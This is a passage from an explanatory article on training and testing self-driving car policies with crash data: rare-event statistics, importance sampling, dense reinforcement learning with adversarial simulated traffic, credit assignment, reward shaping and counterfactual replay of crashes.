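The policy learned more from the closest safe corrections than from the human driver's path, even though their driving scores were slightly lower, averaging 95.4 compared with 95.8. A small change seems easier to learn from than a completely different plan. The diagnosis helped a little, since removing it lowered the score after the third stage from 88.6 to 88.3.

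The full method raised the collision score by only 0.1, and most of the overall gain came from staying on the road and making more progress. The corrections seem mainly to have kept GRPO from sacrificing safety for progress, since GRPO alone made more progress but lowered the collision score to 97.8. The reward and the benchmark use the same safety tests, so any error in those tests would affect both the training and the results.

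### Crash reports as evidence

Using real crashes avoids simulator errors, but the crashes are hard to turn into training data. Some dashcam footage exists, and the US regulator NHTSA publishes written accounts of crashes, which refer to the vehicles as "V1" and "V2" and give directions by compass. The accounts contain no camera or sensor data, so developers can't train a policy on them directly.

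*The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses about 1,400 of these reports in another way. A language model rewrites each one from the driver's point of view and splits it into descriptions of the road, the car and the obstacles. The system does the same with ordinary driving from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. When the car considers an action, such as merging left, the system finds the most similar past cases and gives them to GPT-4o, a model that handles text and images. GPT-4o classifies the action as unsafe, safe but not what a reasonable driver would do, or reasonable.

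The system consults the reports as evidence when it makes a decision, but they don't change the driving policy. A new crash can therefore be added to the database without retraining a network.

Patrikar and colleagues compared the model's judgements with human labels for 1,275 combinations of scene and action, divided equally among the three categories.

| Evidence given to the model | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
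|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary driving | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

Reading about crashes made the model less cautious. Patrikar and colleagues argue that the crash reports showed the limits of acceptable driving, so the model stopped treating every assertive action as dangerous. It also missed half of the unsafe actions. In many of these cases, the database had no crash similar to the scene, and the model seems to have treated the lack of a match as a sign of safety.

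That is a serious flaw in anything meant to prevent crashes, because a new kind of crash has no match. A slower version also looks up precedents for alternative actions before it decides. It reduced the share of unsafe actions that the model classified as reasonable from 36% to 24%, which is still too many for a car. Patrikar and colleagues expect a larger database to help. They describe the work as an early exploration and say the method may be too slow to use while driving. They suggest using it offline to find risky scenes and check policies, which seems the better use for now.

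### Crashing on purpose

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, collected real crashes by flying a small hobby drone into walls, furniture and other objects 11,500 times. The drone flew for more than 40 hours in 20 indoor environments and crashed about once every 13 seconds.

The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. Its accelerometer registered the impact. It kept returning to its starting point and trying new directions until a collision left it unable to recover. On later flights, the partly trained network steered, so the drone hit only the things the network hadn't yet learned to avoid.

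With the accelerometer, labelling took almost no effort. Gandhi and colleagues labelled images from the start of each flight "go straight" and images from just before the impact "don't", and discarded those in between. They trained a network to tell the two kinds apart. To steer, the drone ran the network on the left part, the whole and the right part of its camera image, and turned towards the side where going straight looked safer. This is ordinary classification and involves no reward or penalty.

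They compared it with a drone that steered by estimating distances from the image, and with people who flew by watching the same camera feed. The figures are average distances flown before a collision, over five flights in each place.

| Place | Distance estimates | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 24.9 m | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Hallway with chairs | 25.5 m | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |
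| Office floor | 14.0 m | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
| Building entrance | 13.4 m | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.1 m | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
| Corridors with right-angle turns | 11.6 m | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |

The crash-trained drone beat the distance-estimating one in all six test places and beat the human pilots in two. It had trained on the office floor and at the building entrance, but the other four places were new to it.

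Gandhi and colleagues could crash their drone 11,500 times because its protective hull was cheap and easy to replace, which made the cost of a crash "negligible". A 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s has 75,000 joules of kinetic energy, compared with a quarter of a joule for a half-kilogram drone at 1 m/s. Destroying 11,500 cars at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $345 million, not counting injuries.

Besides the expense, crashes in traffic are harder to learn from. The drone mostly hit stationary objects, so "don't go straight" was nearly always the right lesson from the last few images before a crash. In traffic, the right response depends on what other people are about to do, and going straight is sometimes the safest choice left. Crashing into foam targets on a test track would avoid injuring people but would leave out most of what they do on real roads.

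A person can instead drive a car badly on purpose without crashing it. Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, proposed that one person swerve within safe limits while a second scores each action from −1 to 1. The policy then learns to steer by minimising

loss = f × (θ − θ̂)²

where f is the score, θ is the angle the person steered and θ̂ is the angle the policy would choose. A positive score pulls the policy's angle towards the person's, and a negative one pushes it away.

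The push can go in the wrong direction. Suppose the person steers at −1 and gets a score of −1, the right angle is +1, and the policy chooses −2. Moving away from −1 takes the policy to −3, which is further from the right angle, and each repeat of the example adds to the error. A policy that tried actions itself could learn that +1 works better, but this one learns only from the recorded angle. Beck and colleagues reduced the weight of the negative examples to limit this effect. In a simulated lane-following test, their best version did better than training on the good examples alone.

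## Learning when failures are rare

A policy that drives well gives its developers very few failures to learn from. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars had a 68% lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or about one every 780,000 miles. (The rate of just under six per million miles given earlier includes minor bumps.) Driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle, so these 64 crashes probably include few mistakes that a policy could learn to avoid.

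### Why rare crashes make the average noisy

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyzes how the rarity of crashes affects training. In its setup, a drive returns −r if it ends in a crash, which happens with probability q, and a value between −1 and 1 otherwise. By the break-even argument, r has to be at least about 1/q, or reckless driving will have a higher expected return than careful driving.

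The variance of the return is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Crashes add qr² to the average square. With q at one per million and r at one million, that is

0.000001 × 1,000,000² = 1,000,000

The average return is between −2 and 0, so subtracting its square lowers the variance by at most 4. The variance is therefore about qr², or one million, and the standard deviation is about 1,000, although nearly every drive has a return between −1 and 1.

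Averaging over N drives gives a standard error of 1,000/√N. Ordinary drives differ by at most 2 points, so a developer trying to detect a modest improvement might need a standard error of 0.1, which takes 100 million drives. At five miles each, those drives would cover ten times the distance in the insurance institute's study, and they would be enough to evaluate only one fixed policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target of one crash per billion drives, for which the same calculation gives 100 billion drives.

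Smaller batches mislead the algorithm here, as they do when it adjusts a multiplier to limit the crash rate. If every safe drive returns +1, the true average is about 0, but 99 in 100 batches of 10,000 drives contain no crash and average +1. Most of the others contain one crash and average about −99.

Changing the penalty doesn't help. Crashes contribute −qr to the average return, and the standard error of that contribution is r√(q/N). Dividing one by the other gives a relative error of

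1/√(qN)

The precision depends only on qN, the expected number of crashes in the sample, because the penalty cancels out. A smaller penalty reduces the noise in the return, but it also reduces the part of the return that discourages crashing by the same factor.

Policy gradient algorithms usually reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, a forecast of the return, from the return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when crashes are rare, because the algorithm has to estimate the baseline from the same drives it trains on. A baseline that accounted for which junctions were dangerous would help a lot, but the algorithm would need data from crashes to learn it.

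Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that a learner needs 1/q drives on average to see one crash, and they treat this as a lower limit for any algorithm that optimizes the average return. The limit assumes that the car meets danger at its natural rate and learns nothing about crashes from drives that end safely. Both assumptions can be relaxed, but the team changed the structure of the driving software instead.

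### Taking crashes out of the learned part

One research team divided the software into two parts. A learned policy decides what the car should try to do, and a hand-written planner finds a path for doing it, rejecting any path that breaks a safety rule. Their example is a double merge, where traffic arrives from the left and the right and some vehicles on each side have to cross to the other.

The policy chooses a target speed and a position across the road, which can be the centre of a lane or the line between two lanes. It also labels each nearby vehicle "give way", "take way" or "offset", which means keeping clear of its path. The planner then looks for the path over the next second that fits these wishes best. For a vehicle labelled "give way", it adds a cost of

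max(0, other vehicle's arrival time − car's arrival time + 0.5)

where both times refer to the point where the paths cross. If the other vehicle gets there at 0.6 seconds and the car at 0.8, the cost is 0.3. The planner can trade this cost against others, such as a deviation from the target speed. It can't trade away the hard constraints, which forbid paths that leave the roadway or come close to where another vehicle will be at about the same moment.

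The learned policy then no longer needs a penalty of a million points. If every return lies between −1 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 1, so estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 takes at most 100 drives instead of 100 million.

Long episodes make the gradient noisier because it sums a term for every decision. A double merge lasts about 250 steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore arranged the decisions in a graph, with "change lane or stay" near the top and the labels for individual vehicles at the bottom. The policy makes the high-level choices about once a second, and the algorithm can evaluate the labels over two or three seconds. Each change cuts the number of steps per episode by about a factor of ten.

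This design relies on the planner for safety, and the planner has the same weaknesses as a runtime safety filter. It can be wrong about other vehicles, and it may not look far enough ahead. It plans one second of driving, but a car at 16 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 3.2 seconds to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used proprietary software and data and call their experiment a demonstration. They published videos of the merges but no crash rates or comparison with other methods.

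Later work supports the general idea. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) found that current planners, which go directly from sensor data to a path, still fail catastrophically in many safety-critical scenarios. Many of these failures broke physical constraints or safety requirements, errors that a hand-written check might catch. *SafetyNet* (2021) put a learned planner with a fallback layer in control of a real car in San Francisco. The planner's training data came from 300 hours of driving. Assuming an average speed of 20 mph and the human crash rate implied by the insurance study, about four per million miles, the chance that those hours included a crash was only about 2%.

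Someone still has to show that the hand-written layer works. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, note that formal safety methods depend on assumptions, such as limits on sensor noise and on how the world can behave. Checking those assumptions in rare, dangerous situations requires the same scarce data.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng define the curse of rarity as the rarity of safety-critical events combined with the huge number of variables in the driving environment, including the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. Engineers often call this the long-tail problem, but Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the distribution isn't what matters. A network could learn a lot about one junction from a hundred crashes there in the same conditions, but a hundred crashes scattered across a country may have very little in common.

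The problem gets worse as the car improves, and it affects the car's vision as well as its decisions. Liu and Feng say common objects can outnumber rare, safety-critical ones by more than a million to one in perception data, while the usual methods for rebalancing a dataset work for ratios up to about a thousand to one.

They also prove a result about how ordinary data can obscure the useful signal. A training algorithm averages the gradients from all the samples in a batch. Suppose the gradients from ordinary samples average to zero in the long run. They don't cancel exactly in any one batch, and the remainder is noise. Setting these gradients to zero removes that noise without changing the expected update.

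Training on critical samples alone reduces the variance of the gradient estimates more when those samples are rarer. If critical and ordinary samples produce gradients of similar size and one sample in a million is critical, training on all the data makes the variance at least a million times as large.

The condition that ordinary samples cancel out is much easier to meet for some tasks than for others. Liu and Feng argue that it holds for a network trained to create danger by controlling the other vehicles in a test. When those vehicles are far from the car, their actions have almost no effect on that goal. A network that drives the car also has to follow lanes, keep up with traffic and reach its destination, all of which it learns from ordinary driving. If a developer deleted the ordinary samples, the expected update would change, and the car could get better at emergencies but worse at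 ordinary driving. Liu and Feng say that the right definition of a critical event will vary by task.

They also discuss responses other than deleting data. They note that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, which suggests that better generalization could replace a lot of crash data. But human learners already have about two decades of experience with moving objects and other people's intentions, so they draw on far more than a hundred hours of experience.

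### How much a crash count can reveal

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, reach a similar conclusion from the statistics of crash prediction. They treat each moment of driving as a coin toss that produces a crash with probability p. Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity, and for a rare event it is about 1/p. A standard result, the Cramér–Rao bound, then says that no unbiased estimate of p from N moments can have a variance below about p/N. The relative error is therefore at least

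√(p/N) / p = 1/√(pN)

The expression is the same as before, with moments in place of drives. A hundred crashes give a relative error of 10%, and Waymo's 64 give 12.5%. If a software update cut the crash rate by a tenth, the change would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

Li and colleagues put p, the probability of a crash at any given moment, between one in a million and one in a billion. At the lower rate, with ten moments per second, recording a hundred crashes would take more than 300 years of continuous driving.

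They propose counting near misses as well, which they define as moments without a crash when a model's estimate of the crash probability is above some threshold. If near misses occur at a rate α, they say the relative error falls to about 1/√((p + α)N). With 100 crashes and 100,000 near misses, it would drop from 10% to 0.3%.

That claim is too strong, because the 0.3% is the error in the combined rate of crashes and near misses. To get the crash rate, a developer has to estimate what share of these dangerous moments end in a crash, and using the same 100 crashes for that estimate brings back the 10% error. The definition is also somewhat circular, since a model has to identify which moments are likely to produce a crash before it can label the near misses.

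Li and colleagues acknowledge that near misses are only loosely connected to crashes. Countless encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and they write that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking dangers but not for quantifying the risk. A ranking may be enough for training, because a policy can learn that one gap is more dangerous than another without anyone knowing how often either leads to a crash. Setting a limit on the crash rate would still require an estimate of the risk.

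### Making danger common and correcting for it

Another way round the limit of 1/q drives per crash is to arrange for danger to occur more often. This is called importance sampling. The tester makes dangerous events more common than they are on real roads, then gives each result a weight to undo the exaggeration:

weight = natural probability / probability in the test

Suppose the driver ahead brakes violently on one drive in 10,000, and the car then crashes one time in 100. The natural crash rate is one per million drives. In the test, the driver ahead brakes violently on half the drives, so the car crashes on 0.5% of them. Each of those crashes has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimated crash rate is

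0.005 × 0.0002 = 0.000001

The answer is correct, and it takes 20,000 drives to collect 100 crashes instead of 100 million.

The method works badly if the tester exaggerates the wrong things. If the test makes cyclists ten times rarer than they are on real roads, a crash with a cyclist gets a weight of about 10, as much as 50,000 of the braking crashes, and a single one would dominate the estimate. A test that leaves out cyclists completely will miss those crashes however long it runs.

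Realistic traffic makes this harder because the weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights for every decision by every vehicle. If a drive includes 100 decisions and each has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, the product can range from 0.00003 to nearly 14,000. Liu and Feng say this variability can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenes, and that many existing methods are therefore limited to short scenes with few vehicles.

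### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained a network to control the traffic around a self-driving car, deciding which vehicle should do something dangerous and when. The car's own driving software didn't change, so the method sped up testing without making the car safer.

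The method starts with a model of ordinary traffic, built from recorded driving, in which vehicles make each manoeuvre about as often as real drivers do. At each step, the algorithm estimates the probability that the car will crash within a short time, such as one second, deliberately erring on the high side. A step where a crash is possible counts as a safety-critical state, and any other step counts as uncritical.

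Next, the algorithm deletes the uncritical steps and joins up the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a 300-step drive is critical only at steps 140 to 142 and 290 to 294. The algorithm keeps those eight steps and treats step 290 as coming right after step 142. If the drive ends in a crash at step 294, the result passes back through seven steps instead of 154 to reach step 140. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps 93% of its strength instead of 21%.

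The network then learns from the shortened drives. Its reward is 0 for a drive without a crash and negative for a drive with one, in proportion to the crash's weight. Heavily weighted crashes are penalised more because they make the final estimate noisy. If the network attempts a crash-causing manoeuvre more often than real drivers would, the resulting crashes have less weight. It learns from drives produced by a fixed set of exaggerated behaviours. When Feng and colleagues instead let it learn from drives it had produced itself, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

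Finally, the car drives among the trained traffic in the test, and each crash gets its weight. Most vehicles behave naturally at most moments, so nearly all the factors multiplied to get that weight are exactly 1. This avoids the large variation that makes ordinary importance sampling unreliable over long drives.

Feng and colleagues checked the deletion step in a simpler experiment, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and received 20 points whenever the car crashed. Deleting the uncritical steps removed 99.3% of all steps, including every step of 80.5% of the drives. Their theorem implies that this reduced the variance of the gradient by about the same percentage. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on every step learned nothing useful.

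The main results come from a separate experiment on a simulated two-lane highway, where each test covered 400 metres.

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 1.58 per 10 million | 3.21 per thousand |
| Approximate number of crashes (calculated) | 37 | 10,100 |
| Tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

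After weighting, the two kinds of traffic produced the same crash rates, mix of crash types, impact speeds and distribution of near misses, to within the precision of the tests.

Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, but the estimate needed only about 2,100 times fewer tests, 91,000 instead of 190 million. The reduction was smaller because crashes with unequal weights provide less information than the same number of equally weighted ones. The required precision therefore took about 290 crashes in the trained traffic, compared with about 30 in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues found a similar reduction in tests at a simulated German roundabout.

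The researchers also drove a real Lincoln MKZ on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles that the car's software treated as real. The method worked for a second simulated car without retraining the traffic, though the speed-up was closer to a thousand times. NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* says the work dealt mainly with moving objects and road geometry, and that the method would need to be extended to cover other conditions such as weather. Without that extension, it can't estimate how often a car crashes because of ice.

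### Training the car on crashes and near misses

Feng and colleagues left training the car itself to future work. Members of the same group worked on it in a 2026 *Nature Communications* study. They had already released the code as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024).

Developers of self-driving cars are familiar with a stage when more training stops making the car safer. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, describes a "seesaw problem" in which fixing one fault brings out another. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, he says developers tend to respond by adding crash data, but that training works better with both crashes and near misses. Near misses were about a thousand times as common as crashes in the simulated tests.

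Looking only at crashes can be misleading. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of the car on 1,010 drives. The car brakes on 1,000 of them and crashes 10 times, and it swerves on the other 10 and crashes 5 times. In a dataset of only crashes, braking looks worse because it caused more of them. Adding the near misses shows that braking failed 1% of the time and swerving failed 50% of the time. The near misses also provide 995 examples of how to get out of the situation, which a crash penalty can't provide.

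This also fits Liu and Feng's theorem. Data can safely be dropped only if it contributes nothing to the expected update, and near misses contribute a great deal. Keeping only the crashes would delete the successes that the algorithm needs for comparison.

The university reports that the vehicle's safety performance improved by 90% in tests at Mcity, where real cars drive among virtual vehicles trained to create difficult situations that rarely occur on the road. This is a much better test than replaying the training scenes, because it uses the car's own sensors and brakes.

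The 90% figure is hard to interpret. The university's article doesn't name the measure that improved, the software it was compared with or the number of tests, and one of its picture captions gives the figure as "up to 90%". If a car crashed in 10% of deliberately dangerous encounters before the training and 1% afterwards, that would be a 90% improvement. But it wouldn't mean 90% fewer crashes on ordinary roads, where the mix of dangers is different and some crashes have causes that the tests don't include. Near misses plausibly improve training, for the reasons above, but the 90% figure is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in traffic.

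An algorithm that treats each near miss as a success may teach the car to escape from tight gaps without teaching it to avoid them. The reward has to rank a near miss above a crash but below a drive on which nothing dangerous happened.

### Does adversarial traffic prepare a car for an unreal world?

Developers can also train a car directly against vehicles trained to make it crash. If an attacking vehicle earns a point for every collision, one that gets good enough will swerve into the car when the car can't avoid it. The car learns nothing useful from such a crash, since every action it could have taken would have led to the same penalty.

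*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) tries to prevent this by having the attacker aim for near misses. The attacker first learns to produce encounters that are dangerous but escapable, then the car learns to evade it and carry on driving, and the cycle repeats. The idea comes partly from educational psychology, where a learner does well with a slightly more capable partner. The method also measures how critical each near miss is, so the danger can increase with the car's ability.

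The usual objection to training in adversarial traffic is that the car learns to expect dangerous driving far more often than it occurs on real roads. Suppose a driver waiting in a side street pulls out in front of the car one time in 100,000 on real roads and one time in ten in the adversarial traffic. The car loses 1 point for slowing down beforehand, which prevents a collision, and 10,000 points if it collides. In the adversarial traffic, failing to slow down loses 1,000 points on average, so the car learns to slow for every waiting driver. On real roads, failing to slow down loses only 0.1 points on average, so slowing at every side street would hold up the traffic behind the car for very little benefit.

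Weighting the training examples fixes this in principle. Each drive on which the other driver pulls out gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, so the average loss from not slowing down becomes

0.1 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 0.1

The car still gets plenty of practice with drivers who pull out, but it weighs the danger by how rarely that really happens.

The correction is accurate only if the natural probability used to calculate it is accurate. If drivers actually pull out one time in 5,000, not slowing down loses 2 points on average, so the car should slow down, but training with the old weights would teach it not to. Estimates for rare behaviour come from very few observations, so the curse of rarity also affects the weights, and errors of this size are quite possible.

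The probability of several dangers occurring together is especially easy to misjudge. Li and colleagues point out that simulators nearly always vary physical conditions independently. If a slippery road, poor visibility and a driver who brakes late each have a probability of one in 1,000, a model that treats them as independent gives all three together a probability of one in a billion. But they tend to occur together in heavy rain, so the true probability might be one in 10,000. The weights would then make those crashes count 100,000 times too little.

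Feng and colleagues showed that weighting works for measuring a car's crash rate. This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that a car trained on weighted crashes drives well. The weights also have to change as the car learns, because when training removes one kind of crash, others become more important. Traffic designed to expose the old faults may then produce these other crashes too rarely to give a reliable estimate.

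The objection applies much more to some driving decisions than to others. Once a driver has pulled out, the car should brake or steer away however often this happens, so unrealistic frequencies do little harm to what it learns about emergency manoeuvres. But how much the car should slow down for a driver who is still waiting depends almost entirely on how often such drivers pull out. It would therefore make sense to use adversarial traffic freely for practising emergencies, and weighted or natural traffic for learning ordinary speed and following distance.

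## Tracing a crash back to earlier decisions

Practising rare dangers provides more crashes to learn from, but the training algorithm must still identify which decisions led to each one. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) towards a parked van that hides part of the pavement. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van and stops in the car's path, 10 metres ahead. The car brakes at its full 7 m/s², but it needs 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 7.5 m/s.

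The impact comes 0.9 seconds after the pedestrian appears. In that time the policy, which makes ten decisions a second, correctly chooses to brake nine times. Its mistake came several seconds earlier, when it did not slow down near a blocked view. If the car had been travelling at 11 m/s, it would have stopped in less than 9 metres.

### Why the braking gets the blame

The crudest rule penalises only the last action, which here is full braking. Spreading the penalty over the drive with a discount factor doesn't help much. With γ = 0.99, each of the nine braking decisions receives more than 90% of the penalty, while a decision five seconds before the crash receives only 61%. The penalty therefore discourages braking more than it discourages the fast approach.

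Counting outcomes over many drives can give the same wrong answer. Suppose the car passes 10,000 vans at this speed and a pedestrian steps out ten times. The car brakes fully each time but still hits six of the pedestrians. A crash then follows full braking 60% of the time and passing a van at this speed 0.06% of the time. Braking looks a thousand times as dangerous because the car brakes fully only when somebody is already in the way.

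Braking should be compared with not braking when the pedestrian is at the same distance. A policy gradient makes this comparison in the long run, as long as the policy sometimes doesn't brake, and the drives without braking end at least as badly. But the errors from individual drives cancel out only after many crashes.

Raising γ to 0.999 increases the share of the crash penalty assigned to a decision five seconds before the crash to 95%, and to one thirty seconds before from 5% to 74%. It also makes the value assigned to each decision depend much more on later events, most of which are unrelated to that decision. The discount applies per decision, so halving the decision rate without changing γ doubles how far back in time the penalty extends.

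### Passing the blame back through forecasts

Temporal-difference learning updates the critic's forecast V for each situation using the forecast for the next one:

V(this situation) ← V(this situation) + αA

Here A is the comparison with the critic's forecast that the actor also uses to update the policy, and the learning rate α scales the correction. Suppose α is 0.1, the crash penalty is −100, every forecast starts at zero and there is no discount. The first crash lowers the forecast for the final situation to −10 and changes no other forecast. The second lowers it to −19 and lowers the forecast for the situation before it to −1. The penalty's effect moves back one decision per crash, so at ten decisions per second it takes 50 crashes to reach back five seconds. Real systems learn faster because they reuse stored drives, and because updating a neural network's forecast for one situation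 also changes its forecasts for similar ones.

With accurate forecasts, braking decisions get no blame for the crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one pass in 1,000, and a car at 14 m/s always hits them. The forecast is −0.1 as the car approaches the van at that speed, and −100 once a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead. It drops when the pedestrian appears, before the car brakes, and then stays at −100 until the impact, so A is zero for every braking decision.

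Grading the penalty by impact speed gives the braking some credit. If the penalty grows with the square of speed, it is 100 points for hitting the pedestrian at 14 m/s and about 29 at 7.5 m/s. For a policy that brakes half the time, the forecast when the pedestrian appears is about −64, so a drive with full braking ends about 36 points better than forecast.

The drop of 99.9 points still counts against whatever the car was doing in the tenth of a second when the pedestrian stepped out. That drop cancels out over a thousand passes, because each of the other 999 ends 0.1 points better than forecast. A much smaller number counts against the approach speed, the difference between −0.1 for passing the van at 14 m/s and about zero at 11 m/s. The critic has to learn that difference from a crash that happens once in a thousand passes.

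A multi-step return waits longer before relying on the critic:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(situation n steps later)

With n = 1, the estimate has low variance because it includes chance events from only a tenth of a second. But it has high bias, meaning systematic error, whenever the critic is wrong. If the critic hasn't learned that vans can hide people, the estimate assigns no blame to approaching one fast. With n = 50, the estimate for a decision includes a crash five seconds later, which reduces the bias, but it also includes everything else that happened in those five seconds, which raises the variance. The full return doesn't depend on any forecast and has the highest variance.

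Many algorithms blend these estimates. Generalized advantage estimation adds up the one-step surprises δ, each calculated like A:

advantage = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the full return minus the forecast. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, with γ = 0.99, a surprise five seconds later counts for (0.99 × 0.95)⁵⁰, or about 5%, instead of the 61% it would count for with γ alone. A developer who chose γ to cover five seconds may therefore get much less reach than expected, unless the critic has already learned to forecast the danger.

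Skipping steps also shortens the path. Feng and colleagues describe their dense learning method, which deletes the steps where no crash is imminent, as temporal-difference learning that uses only critical states. This suited their task of training test traffic to cause crashes. If used to train the car, the method could delete the decision that led to the crash. Five seconds before the impact, the car is 67 metres from where the pedestrian will stand, and a check covering only the next second would probably class that moment as uncritical.

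### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A developer could also deduct points for the fast approach directly, so that the policy gets its feedback seconds before any crash. This is a shaping reward, and it can change which policy scores best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that can't:

F = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(this situation)

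The potential Φ is any function that gives each situation a score. Suppose Φ is −10 while the car approaches a blocked view at more than 11 m/s, and 0 everywhere else. A car that enters the approach above that speed immediately receives 0.99 × (−10) − 0 = −9.9. Each further step above that speed earns 0.1, and leaving the approach earns 10. After discounting, these rewards add up to zero.

They cancel for any Φ. Over an episode of T steps, each situation's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last:

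F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, the total is −Φ(start), which no action can change. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Because of the condition at the end of the episode, a car that crashes while still approaching too fast gets its 10 points back at the moment of impact. Withholding those points may be a good idea, but it would raise the penalty for crashing at speed by up to 10 points, which changes the task.

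With ordinary shaping, the car doesn't get deducted points back. If it loses a flat 10 points for every fast approach, passing a van at 14 m/s loses it 10.1 points, although the expected crash penalty is only 0.1. The car will then slow for every van, even where the delay matters much more than the risk. Knox and colleagues found a milder case in their survey, in which a racing car received points for staying near the centre of the track. Its developers acknowledged that this was partly why it missed the fastest lines. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to added rewards that didn't come from a potential. They also proved that only rewards that do are certain to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task.

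This shaping moves feedback earlier, but because of the guarantee, it can't change which policy is best. If the crash penalty is too small to justify slowing near vans, the best policy still won't slow. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, adding such rewards produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial forecasts. In the example, the critic would start with an estimate of −10 for a fast approach and gradually correct it from experience.

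A good potential can greatly reduce the number of crashes a car needs to learn from, but a bad one introduces errors that the critic must correct. The method also doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested it on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed, though the results were less sensitive to the size of the shaping rewards than with ordinary reward shaping.

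### Replaying the crash with one action changed

A simulator allows a more direct test. If it saves the complete state at every step, a developer can return to successive moments before the crash, change what the car does and let the scene run again. In the example, braking fully from slightly earlier moments gives:

| Full braking begins | Distance to the pedestrian's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
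| When the pedestrian appears | 10.0 m | Hits at 7.5 m/s |
| 0.1 s earlier | 11.4 m | Hits at 6.0 m/s |
| 0.2 s earlier | 12.8 m | Hits at 4.1 m/s |
| 0.3 s earlier | 14.2 m | Stops 0.2 m short |

The last moment at which the car could avoid the crash is therefore 0.3 seconds before the pedestrian appears. The pedestrian is still hidden then, so training the policy to brake fully at that moment would teach it to make emergency stops beside parked vans for no visible reason. Four seconds before the pedestrian appears, the car is 66 metres away, and braking at 1.5 m/s² would be enough. The policy should learn to slow gently at a point where the van is visible, so the search should go further back than the last moment at which the crash was avoidable.

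A collision often results from decisions made several seconds earlier, so *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) searches a window of time before each failure. Its examples include a collision with pedestrians.

The outcome of a replay also depends on how the car drives after the changed action. In *XMind* (2026), a method that uses a language model to drive, the simulator copies a saved state and carries out one alternative action for a single decision interval. A simple policy then takes over, either one that follows the vehicle ahead or one that always picks the action with the lowest estimated risk. *XMind* counts the alternative action as recoverable if at least one of the two policies avoids a collision, and it repeats the test under several traffic conditions.

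Such a test can be too strict or too lenient. It treats a recoverable action as unrecoverable if neither policy avoids the crash. If car-following works in one traffic condition and risk-avoidance works in another, the action passes in both, even though a real car wouldn't know in advance which policy to use.

A crash may also trace back to more than one decision. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a recorded scene in which a vehicle enters the car's path from the side as the car approaches a red light. The original policy crashed, but an edited version passed safely after three brief changes to its driving. When the researchers removed the changes one at a time, removing either of the first two caused a crash, and removing the third left the car less room as it passed. Since the first two changes were both necessary, a search for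 a single decisive action would have given an incomplete answer.

Restarting just before a crash can also help in training. *ESCAPE* (2026), a study of collision avoidance in cluttered spaces rather than on roads, compared restarting the whole task after a collision with going back only 15 steps. On hard tasks, the short rollback had a 73% success rate, against 68% for the full restart. The full restart did best on easy tasks, and the researchers preferred a mixture of the two.

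*CRAFT* (2026) scores imagined futures instead of running each alternative in full. Each future gains points for progress and loses points for broken rules and collisions, with a larger deduction for a faster first impact. This provides plenty of feedback, but the feedback is only as accurate as the imagined futures. The method therefore adds a second reward, calculated from the action the car actually takes in the CARLA simulator, to correct errors in the first.

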